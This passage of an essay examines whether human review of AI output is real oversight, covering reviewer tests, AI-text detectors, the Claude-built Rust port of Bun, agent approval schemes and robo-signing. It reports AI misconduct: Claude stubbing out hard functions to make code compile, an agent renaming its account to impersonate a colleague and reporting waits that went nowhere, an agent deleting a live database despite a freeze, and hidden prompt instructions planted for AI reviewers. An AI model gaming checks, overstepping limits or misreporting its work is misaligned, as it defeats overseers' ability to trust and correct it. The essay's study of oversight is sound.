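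Some influence from the system's recommendation is reasonable when a case is close and the system has a good record, so the test works best on files where the evidence clearly points one way. The tester can also keep the recommendation and change the evidence. If the tester edits a bank statement to show that the suspicious payment was a salary, and the employee still approves the freeze, she probably didn't read the statement.

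The result could matter legally because the EU Court of Justice asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, and this test would measure how strongly it does.

Asking reviewers whether the machine influenced them is much less reliable. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents relied on those prices as much as undergraduates did, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. In a 2026 trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, an AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose it 86% of the time.

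The test fails if reviewers recognise a file and repeat their first answer, so different people should see the two versions. The files should be invented or closed cases.

### Reviewers who hand the work to another model

A reviewer can also paste the output into a chatbot and pass on its comments as her own. This may improve the catch rate. The best single AI system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But the worst found only 30, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

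The employer has then measured the chatbot rather than the person named as the reviewer. This matters if a law requires human involvement, or if the chatbot and the system that wrote the output make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites research that found that models favour their own writing when judging, and that their errors become more alike as they improve.

A chatbot can also do a less thorough review if the user suggests that errors are rare. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. It let no wrong figures through when the instructions gave the true error rate. When they said errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. A person who writes "this is usually fine, just give it a quick look" might get a similar result.

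An employer can test a reviewer's ability most directly by occasionally having her review work that contains seeded errors, without AI help. The employer can also ask her to explain one of her findings in conversation.

Academic conferences have tried using software meant to recognise AI-written text on peer reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 reviews that people had written by 2017, before modern chatbots, and used AI models to produce versions with varying amounts of human input. The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did best. The table gives the share of each kind of review that these two labelled "AI" in the harder of two sets.

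| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the wording | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their wording but not to write the content. At the NeurIPS conference, which had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, a false alarm rate of about 3% could mean some 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce such a rule. Under a complete ban on AI use, those alarms would be correct, but most AI polishing would go unnoticed, because the detector Pangram labelled about three-quarters of the polished reviews "Human".

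Tools that disguise AI text make detectors less reliable. After one such tool rewrote fully AI-generated reviews, Pangram labelled only 45% of them "AI" and another 48% "Mixed". Reviewers who ran their own polished text through the same tool as a precaution would be more likely to be flagged. GPTZero labelled 66% of polished reviews "AI" after the tool rewrote them, up from 3% before.

For oversight, the third row of the table is the most important. A detector will usually give the same label to someone who studied a paper, noted its main weaknesses and had a model write them up as to someone who never opened the paper. A person who types "Sound method, a few typos" without reading anything will probably pass. Detectors examine wording, so they can't show whether anybody checked the work. Their results are at most a reason to ask the reviewer questions.

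In 2026, the ICML conference hid instructions in white text in papers, directing any AI model to include a secret marker in its review. A marker is much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score, but this method only catches reviewers who give the model the file and keep the marked wording.

### Overloaded, unskilled or never meant to find anything

A low catch rate can have several causes. Before blaming the reviewer, an employer should check that she has the competence, time, information and authority to do the job. Ghanem lists a way to measure each one. The reviewer's catch rate on seeded errors without AI help measures her competence, and is better evidence than a training certificate. Comparing her typical review time with the time allowed, and checking the length of the queue, shows whether she has enough time. A check of past decisions shows whether she had the evidence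 and the machine's stated uncertainty in front of her. How long she takes to stop the system in a drill measures her authority.

Kasneci and Kasneci add another useful check on authority, which is whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. An override button is little evidence of authority if a manager later reverses every override.

The results of the different tests usually point towards one explanation.

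| Test | Overloaded reviewer | Unskilled reviewer | Sign-off never meant to find anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | Too few | Enough | Often too few, and managers know it |
| Seeds caught in normal work | Few, especially late in the day | Few, mostly easy ones | Almost none, even easy ones |
| Seeds caught with ample time | Many more | Still few | Depends on the person |
| Altered recommendations | Follows them more as the queue grows | Follows them on difficult cases | Follows them nearly always |
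| Objections | Lead to corrections | Lead to corrections | Are rare, or change nothing |

Suppose two reviewers each catch three of 14 planted errors in normal work. The employer then halves their workload and repeats the test with new errors of similar difficulty. The first reviewer catches 11 and the second catches four. An improvement as large as the first reviewer's would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so that reviewer was probably overloaded, and training would have wasted money. The second reviewer may need training or a different job.

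A third reviewer might catch 12 of 14 errors when she knows about the test and none when she doesn't. This shows that she has the skill to review, and if she has enough time, she isn't using it. She may be lazy, or she may have learned that rejecting an output only causes trouble. Her record of objections can help separate these explanations. If she used to object and her manager kept overruling her, her employer taught her to approve everything.

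What managers do with the results of a reviewer test is better evidence of their intentions than the test itself, which cannot show what they intended. An employer may not have realised that checking 300 freezes takes 30 hours. But an employer who has done that calculation, seen the reviewer miss all 14 seeded errors and left the workload at 300 can no longer believe that the review is there to catch errors.

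## Judging review of AI-written code, agent actions and proofs

Some AI output is too large for anyone to read in full, unlike a batch of 300 account freezes, where an employee can at least open every file. The people who vouch for such output rely on tests, proof checkers and other AI systems. Whether this counts as human oversight depends on what those checks can find and what the person does with the results.

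### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and its command-line tool is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days as the only engineer in charge, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the rewrite looking good. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding agent and found the version number of an unreleased Bun, which fits Sumner's statement that the agent already runs on the Rust version.

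The Zig program had 535,496 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading it would take about 1,340 hours, and 11 days contain only 264. The change that Sumner finally approved added just over a million lines. If he had read at that rate for 12 hours a day, he would have covered about 5% of them in 11 days.

Sumner doesn't claim to have read all the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, read over the resulting rules, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. One Claude instance wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems, and when he found one, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get code to compile, and writing long comments to justify its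 workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in a third language and so could test the Rust program the same way it had tested the Zig one. On one version of Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests that made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner approved the change once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, though he doesn't say how much or which files.

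Sumner exercised real oversight of the process. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and he kept the work going until none did. A cosmetic sign-off would have gone through at any stage. But he was monitoring how the code was written, so his signature doesn't show that he had reviewed any particular line.

Users and developers later found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. The team has fixed them all. The tests had passed, so they must have missed all 19. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value in the code that stores long filenames. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The comment beside the value described it as a stand-in. A person who read that line would probably have asked about it, but two AI reviewers had let it through.

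### Reviewers that share a model

Sumner kept the writer and the reviewers apart because, as he puts it, the Claude that wrote the code wants it to be accepted. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning. This should stop them from adopting a bad argument, but they were the same model as the writer and could miss the same errors.

Ghanem gives a formula for the cost of shared blind spots:

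P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the writer makes a mistake in a given piece of code, and t is the chance that the reviewer misses it. Multiplying the two averages gives the overall chance that a mistake is made and missed only if the covariance is zero, which means code that is hard to write is no harder than usual to review.

Suppose half the files are easy and half are hard. The writer makes a mistake in 2% of the easy files and 18% of the hard ones, and a reviewer misses 5% of the mistakes in easy files and 35% in hard ones. After review, 3.2% of files still contain a mistake. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 20%, gives only 2%, because it ignores that most mistakes are in the hard files, where the reviewer misses more. A second reviewer with the same miss rates lowers the figure to 1.1%, compared with 0.4% if calculated from the averages.

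The Rust compiler is a more independent check because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. It refuses to build ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it, a mistake behind many of Bun's old crashes. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which Bun needs to work with libraries in other languages. Those blocks hold about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines. The compiler has therefore reduced an impossible reading job to a manageable one that would take one person about 68 hours, though Sumner doesn't report that anybody has done it.

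The old program also made this job unusually easy to check, since it defined what the new one should do. A team building a new feature has no old program to compare it with. Even when there is one, comparing the two programs can't show that the old behaviour was right. Claude copied a counting error from the Zig code, and one of the 19 regressions exposed it.

The most useful missing evidence is the rate at which the checks catch errors. Programmers can measure this with mutation testing, in which they deliberately break a program in, say, 100 places and count how many breaks the tests detect. A list of the files Sumner read would also help, particularly if he had picked them at random.

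### Who owns the Rust version?

Sumner's contribution to the new code looks weak under the US tests for authorship. He set the rules, designed the process and rejected bad results, much like the woman in *S.O.S. v. Payday* who told programmers what her company's software should do. The US Copyright Office would probably treat most of that as ideas and methods, and not credit him with the choices Claude made in each line.

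However, Sumner wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig. He wrote the first version of Bun himself over a year, before he used language models. Any protected expression that survives the translation should still be protected, as Kashtanova's drawing was in *Rose Enigma*, so a human may own more of the AI's output when it follows the human's code more closely. Not all of that expression would belong to Sumner or his employer, because Bun began as a line-for-line port of another developer's program.

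The legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz thinks the software industry makes the question of who owns AI output urgent. In *AI has no copyright?* (2026), he cites company figures that AI writes 75% of new code at Google and roughly 80% at OpenAI. If AI output never had copyright, much of what one of the world's most profitable industries produces would be in the public domain, even though licences, company valuations and mergers all depend on software copyright. He thinks either much software is unprotected or the law has to adapt, unless existing law can already deal with the problem. He also points out that the famous refusals to register copyright in AI output, including those Allen and Thaler received, are all American.

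The last point is the strongest, because the British rule, which treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, would suit Sumner or his employer much better than American law does. The economic argument is weaker, because an industry's need for copyright doesn't show that a given line of code has a human author. Companies can also keep their code secret or protect it by contract, but those options are little use for a program like Bun, whose code is public and whose licence can impose conditions only if somebody has rights in the code.

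### DeepMind's 88%

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Chinese technology site Huxiu explains the calculation in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). DeepMind classed 11.9% of its merge requests, or proposals to add code, as fully autonomous because a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The 88.1% is all the remaining merge requests, so it doesn't measure oversight.

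The figure therefore depends on how many instructions a person gave. An engineer who gives one instruction and reads every line of the code falls in the 11.9%, while one who gives five and reads nothing falls in the 88.1%. Bun's port would count among the changes with human involvement even though nobody read most of the code, because Sumner kept instructing Claude.

Huxiu takes the 88.1% to mean that researchers had to set the direction, make repeated corrections or even rewrite core modules by hand. Some surely did, but a change that took three short prompts would also be in that group. Those prompts wouldn't make the engineer an author of the code, and we can't tell from the count whether the AI would have failed without them.

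Counting instructions makes more sense for DeepMind's question of how far AI had taken over its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that "humans remain involved" as parts of it become automated. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports a separate claim by Google that human developers review that code. To judge this claim, an outsider would need to know how long the developers spend reviewing the code and how many planted errors they catch.

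### Approving steps, approving plans and auditing afterwards

An agent's actions can take effect immediately, while code has no effect until someone runs it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had administrator powers in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex, and sent its question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

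A person could have reviewed this run in three ways.

| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | What they would probably notice | What they could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | One proposed action, often without the results that led to it | The renaming, if the request showed whose account it was | The renaming and the message |
| Approving the plan | The intended steps before work starts | Nothing, since asking Alex and copying the code is a sensible plan | The whole task, but no later departure from the plan |
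| Auditing afterwards | The full record and the outcome | The renaming, the misdirected message and the long wait | Nothing in this run, though they could correct the account name |

Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside it. A reviewer who had to approve all 98 might well have been clicking by habit when the renaming came up. Software that asked for approval only of actions with outside effects would have left her two decisions and plenty of time for each. The software would first have to recognise those actions, which is easier when the agent uses structured commands because, as Zhu and Cai explain, such a command names the operation and its details and lets the receiving service check them. A reviewer can learn very little from a request to click at a certain point on the screen.

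Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but many errors begin after the plan. Wang and colleagues traced where the error began in 95 failed runs. In 37 of them, it began while someone was setting up the task or an agent was deciding what to do. In the other 58, it began while agents were carrying out steps, interpreting results, checking their work or finishing up. Someone who reviewed the opening plan perfectly would still have missed those 58 errors, and some of the 37 too, since agents also change their plans midway.

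In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. If an approval request shows only the next command, the reviewer doesn't see this evidence. Showing the command beside the latest result that conflicts with the agent's assumptions would help, if software can find that result.

Auditors see all of this, but late, and the typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through a run. Restoring the agent's own state from before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Auditors also need the full record. In 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, a content filter stopped the agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

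Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate the runs and included no human reviewers, so these figures show what people could have seen but don't measure what they would have caught. A better study would give the same runs to three groups of reviewers, each using a different method for the same total time, and count the harmful actions each group stopped.

Ghanem suggests combining the methods by having an accountable person decide in advance which actions an agent may take by itself, mainly those that the organisation can reverse in time. The agent takes these at once and people audit them later. All other actions need approval first, and the agent can't take any that are too urgent to wait for it. Software has to enforce these limits, since an agent may not follow its instructions. In 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database even though its instructions declared a freeze on changes.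 The vendor responded by separating live data from test data, improving its ability to reverse changes and adding a planning-only mode.

Authorship rarely matters when an agent does something like rename an account. When an agent produces a document, a reviewer who approves the plan for it has no stronger claim to authorship than one who approves the document itself. Either reviewer would be claiming authorship by adoption.

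### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the strictest automated check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and axioms. Fluent wording doesn't affect the result, and the program checks every step equally thoroughly, however long the proof is.

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

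The certificate settles whether the formal statement is true, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables each equal +1 or −1 and whose values always stay between 0 and 1. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. The minimum influence may depend on the polynomial's variance and degree, but not on the number of variables.

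Suppose someone writing the formal version accidentally lets that minimum depend on the number of variables too. The problem then becomes easy, because the variables' influences always add up to at least the variance. With 1,000 variables and a variance of 0.1, for example, one variable must have an influence of at least 0.0001. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can again manage the review. The link to quantum computers needs a separate check because it depends on a further argument that starts from the result about polynomials. Ghanem makes a similar point about seL4, an operating-system core whose formal proof of correctness depends on its specification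 and on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

Like the charity's checker, experts who work through such a proof are overseers but not authors. Their understanding adds little to the certainty Lean already provides about the individual steps, but it lets mathematicians explain why the result is true and use the ideas elsewhere.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did more than check the proof in their October 2026 paper, which refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve some basic problems. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could substantially improve on that exponent. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring its overheads. A proof checker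 could confirm the exponent, but it takes a person to see that the result matters because so much other work relied on the old assumption.

An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, according to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The note works like a copyright disclaimer. The researchers can own their wording but not the theorem, which nobody can own. Their mathematical credit is for the improvements, and readers would need to compare the model's proof with the published one to see how large those were.

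Reworking a proof is also good evidence of having checked it, better than a signature or a long reading time, because people can seldom strengthen an argument they don't follow. But reworking can introduce new mistakes, as it could in the damp report, so the final version also needs to be checked.

### When an automated check counts as a person's oversight

Sumner's tests, an agent's enforced limits and a Lean certificate can all stop a bad output when no person is looking. The person who set up the check can reasonably take some credit for this, just as a shopkeeper who installs a smoke alarm has done something about fires that start at night. But the check counts as that person's oversight only under certain conditions.

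A reviewer who relies on an automated check must know what it requires and what it leaves out. Every such check compares an output with a stated requirement. Ghanem argues that only the people a system is for are entitled to decide whether that requirement is right. Someone who uses Lean to check a proof, but hasn't read the statement being proved, can confirm that the proof is valid without knowing what it proves.

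The check must also be able to catch the AI's mistakes. Compilers and proof checkers do this well within their limits because they don't depend on a model's judgment. A second AI system helps less. Ghanem cites an experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote to the same specification. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Many failures remained because the programs tended to fail together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

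A failed check must then stop the output, and the AI system must not be able to weaken the check. If Claude had been free to delete failing tests, passing every test would not have shown that the port worked, so Sumner's confirmation that the tests were running was an important part of his oversight. He also had to respond to what the tests missed. After the port, his team set up software that continuously feeds Bun's parsers unexpected inputs, which has led to about 15 fixes that people review.

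A claim to oversee a system should be limited to what the checks can support. Otherwise, anyone with a few tests could make it. An engineer whose tests catch 95 of 100 planted errors can say that she oversees the program for errors of that kind, but not that she has reviewed the code. If she has never measured how many planted errors her tests catch, she can say only that the program passed them.

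For decisions about people, even a very good check may not be enough. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, designing a system doesn't count as human involvement in its individual decisions. A customer's circumstances may also include something nobody thought to test for, whereas Bun's tests could cover so much because the old program had already settled what the new one should do. A lender could program its system to block any freeze on an account that receives a salary, which would be worthwhile oversight of the system. But a customer whose wages arrive through her sister's account would still need someone to look at her case.

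## How empty review shifts blame and how to discourage it

A review that catches no errors can still help the organisation that pays for it shift blame to the reviewer. Suppose an account freeze leaves a customer unable to pay her rent, and she complains to the lender whose employee approves 300 freezes a day. The lender can answer that a trained person examined her case and agreed with the software. The lender bought the software, set the daily number and decided how many people to hire, but its answer draws attention to the employee's approval. The employee's name is also on the record if the customer takes the matter further.

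Empty review can arise without anyone planning it. A company buys software because it works faster than people do. A cautious lawyer then asks for a human to approve the results, and the budget covers only one. A manager sets a target to keep the queue moving, which the reviewer can meet only by signing quickly instead of checking properly.

### Four hundred affidavits a day

American mortgage companies ran such a process long before chatbots were common. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must prove the debt in court. It usually does this with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the facts. In 2010, lawyers contesting foreclosures questioned some of the people who signed these affidavits. The signers described what the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial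 Foreclosure Processes* calls "robo-signing", in which a few people sign very large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

Jeffrey Stephan headed the document processing team at GMAC, later called Ally Financial. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team verified them. American Banker's *New Jersey Lifts Last State Ban on Foreclosures by Robo Signers* reports that he signed 400 affidavits a day, which would have left 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that his job was to read the files for accuracy and legal justification, and that his employer halted evictions in 23 states after he admitted he hadn't read them.

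Stephan was wrong to swear to facts he had not checked, whatever his workload. But a Florida court had sanctioned GMAC for robo-signing four years earlier and ordered it to change its procedures, so by 2010 the company could hardly blame the problem on one man's carelessness. At JPMorgan Chase, Beth Ann Cottrell testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." Each signature depends on the one below it, and the lowest may depend on a computer record that nobody has compared with the loan file.

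Ally later created a nine-day training course for its reviewers and began providing the loan note, the mortgage and any transfers of it in individual cases. The documents probably help more than the course, because a judge or homeowner can compare them with the affidavit without trusting the person who signed it.

### Claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program checked whether Cigna accepted each test for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna called the reporting "biased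 and incomplete", said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna allotted four minutes for another kind of decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance. At that rate, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 60 doctors.

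An internal presentation shows why Cigna might not have wanted to pay for genuine review. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the program's list. It estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Genuine review would therefore have cost more than the denial saved. Cigna added the test to the list. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

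Debby Day worked in a different part of Cigna, where doctors decided individual cases that nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 doctors compare their output. The reporters worked out that a doctor's score was the number of cases multiplied by the time Cigna allotted for each, divided by the hours worked. That formula exactly reproduced 87% of the scores, though Cigna said it might be inaccurate.

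Under the formula, a doctor who spends eight minutes on a case allotted four scores 50%. Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk dismissal, which would have left her less than six minutes for such a case. She used the extra time to check the files. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing a scan of the patient's neck, but Day noticed that the injury was to the hip. She asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. Cigna replied that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp recommendations, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that Day was a "disgruntled former employee".

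### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define a wrong that fits some of these arrangements. A person or organisation launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a go-between, which may be a process, a person or another body, a causal part in that area.
3. It presents the go-between's actions as neutral, reliable or relevant.
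4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of events for which it is responsible.

In their first example, which doesn't involve a computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do so herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided.

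If the former Cigna employees described the system accurately, Cigna's denial letters come close to meeting all five conditions. The insurer is responsible for refusing to pay, and it has a doctor sign. The letter calls the test "not medically necessary", which suggests that the doctor made a medical judgment about this patient. The patient may then argue with that supposed judgment when the real reason for the refusal is the list. Rubel and colleagues add that an organisation can launder its agency even when the decision is right. A patient who didn't need the test would still have no way to ask for the company's real reason for refusing to pay.

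Honest delegation can look the same as a sham from outside. In a second version of the example, the head of department also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but appoints it because she believes departments should govern themselves. Rubel and colleagues count only the first committee as a sham. The two cases differ largely in motive, which a student or patient can't observe. But an organisation that delegates honestly gives its reviewers the means to disagree and changes the outcome when they do, and outsiders can test for both.

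### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person without anyone arranging it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, protecting the system's reputation. Elish also mentions the term "liability sponges" for such operators.

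One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank that remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Yet managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

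Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the reports left out the people who designed the control room and skimped on maintenance. The same distinction matters in her opening case, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver was at fault and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but she was the only one the criminal courts held to account.

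A crumple zone can form by accident, whereas agency laundering involves misdirection. A reviewer is an obvious person to blame because her approval is the last human act before the harm and is recorded with her name and the time. The software's designers and the manager who set the target acted months earlier and seldom signed anything that mentions the customer.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

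Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) extends the argument from individual organisations to the law. He claims that people are bad at correcting algorithms, even when they have real discretion. In his view, rules that require human oversight therefore do harm, because they reassure the public about flawed systems and shift accountability from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who operate it.

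Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false match by facial recognition software. All three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the detectives could have investigated more thoroughly, but thinks the leaders who chose the software and the companies that sold it were more responsible for the arrest.

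Green also finds a contradiction in *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court let judges consult a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, stronger safeguards are needed than a judge's discretion.

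Parts of Green's argument are out of date. He complained in 2021 that no policy defined meaningful oversight, but California's rules and the UK regulator's draft guidance now do so in some detail. He also cites a study that partly contradicts him, in which staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of the tool's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a more constructive answer. It treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and says that an overseer is effective if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. The system's design, the person and the working environment can all help or hinder this. On that view, a bad review is a reason to change those conditions, and does not show that review is pointless.

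This is a good reply to Green's first claim, because reviewers correct systems better in some workplaces than in others. It is a weaker reply to the second, because a police force with excellent reviewers would find it even easier to defend facial recognition to people who object to the surveillance itself. However, any safeguard can make a system look respectable in this way, including Green's. He wants agencies to publish a written justification, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee the system, and to win public approval before using it. An agency could hide behind that justification too, although its critics would at least have evidence to examine.

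### Signs that a review exists to take the blame

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what power to overrule. An organisation that can't give those details about its own review probably hasn't designed it to catch anything. Other signs of empty review are harder to interpret, because most have an innocent explanation.

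| Sign | What it can look like | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A quota that leaves no time to check | 400 affidavits a day | Most items need only a brief look, and careful reviewers meet the quota too |
| Penalties for slow reviews or overrides | A doctor must speed up or face dismissal | The reviewer is slow without being more accurate |
| No power to stop an output | Reviewers can comment, but the output goes ahead | Somebody else reads the comments and acts in time |
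| Nobody measures accuracy | Managers count cases but not successful appeals | A separate team checks quality |
| Blame always ends with the most junior person | Staff face discipline after an error, but the target stays the same | The reviewer broke a rule that colleagues with the same workload kept |

The last sign is the most telling because it concerns what an organisation does once it knows about an error. An employer who wants fewer errors will normally examine the workload and the software as well as the reviewer, but one who only needs somebody to blame can stop at the reviewer, and the next person hired will be given the same target.

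### Rules that hold the signer to account

Several professions and projects already try to stop people from signing work they haven't checked. Engineering rules put the burden on the individual engineer, who may seal only work done under her "responsible charge" and risks her licence if she seals unchecked plans, as NSPE's Engineer A did. The rules also let her tell an impatient client that the law forbids her to sign plans she hasn't checked.

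In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims have support in law and evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one New York lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The federal rule normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, so the firm can't easily leave the signer to pay alone.

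Thousands of people contribute code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project's documentation forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only humans can legally certify this. The human who adds the line must review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

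Publishers have another problem, because the people who submit work aren't the ones who have to review it. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review by two major computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. That year arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. In 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month. Both restrictions apply to careful authors as well as careless ones.

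Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its financial reports and vouch for the internal controls that produce the figures. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report. The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the same act tightened auditing and created a new regulator for auditors.

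| Rule | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' responsible charge | Gives the signer a legal reason to refuse | The employer finds a less careful engineer |
| Sanctions on lawyers | Makes the signer, and usually the firm, pay | The penalty is small, or nobody looks up the cases |
| The kernel's human-only certification | Makes a person answerable for every contribution | The person adds the line without reading the code |
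| arXiv's submission limit | Reduces the amount to review | Careful authors wait, while careless ones can still post two papers a month |
| Executives' certification | Puts the people who set budgets on record | They collect signatures from subordinates and rely on those |

These rules work best when the signer can control the amount of work, or when somebody else has a reason to check it. An executive can hire more accountants, and a lawyer's opponent will look up a doubtful case. But an employee with 300 freezes to approve can't hire anybody, and the customer doesn't see the file. Having her sign a sterner declaration would do little except get her in more trouble when a freeze turns out to be wrong.

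### Signatures that say what the signer checked

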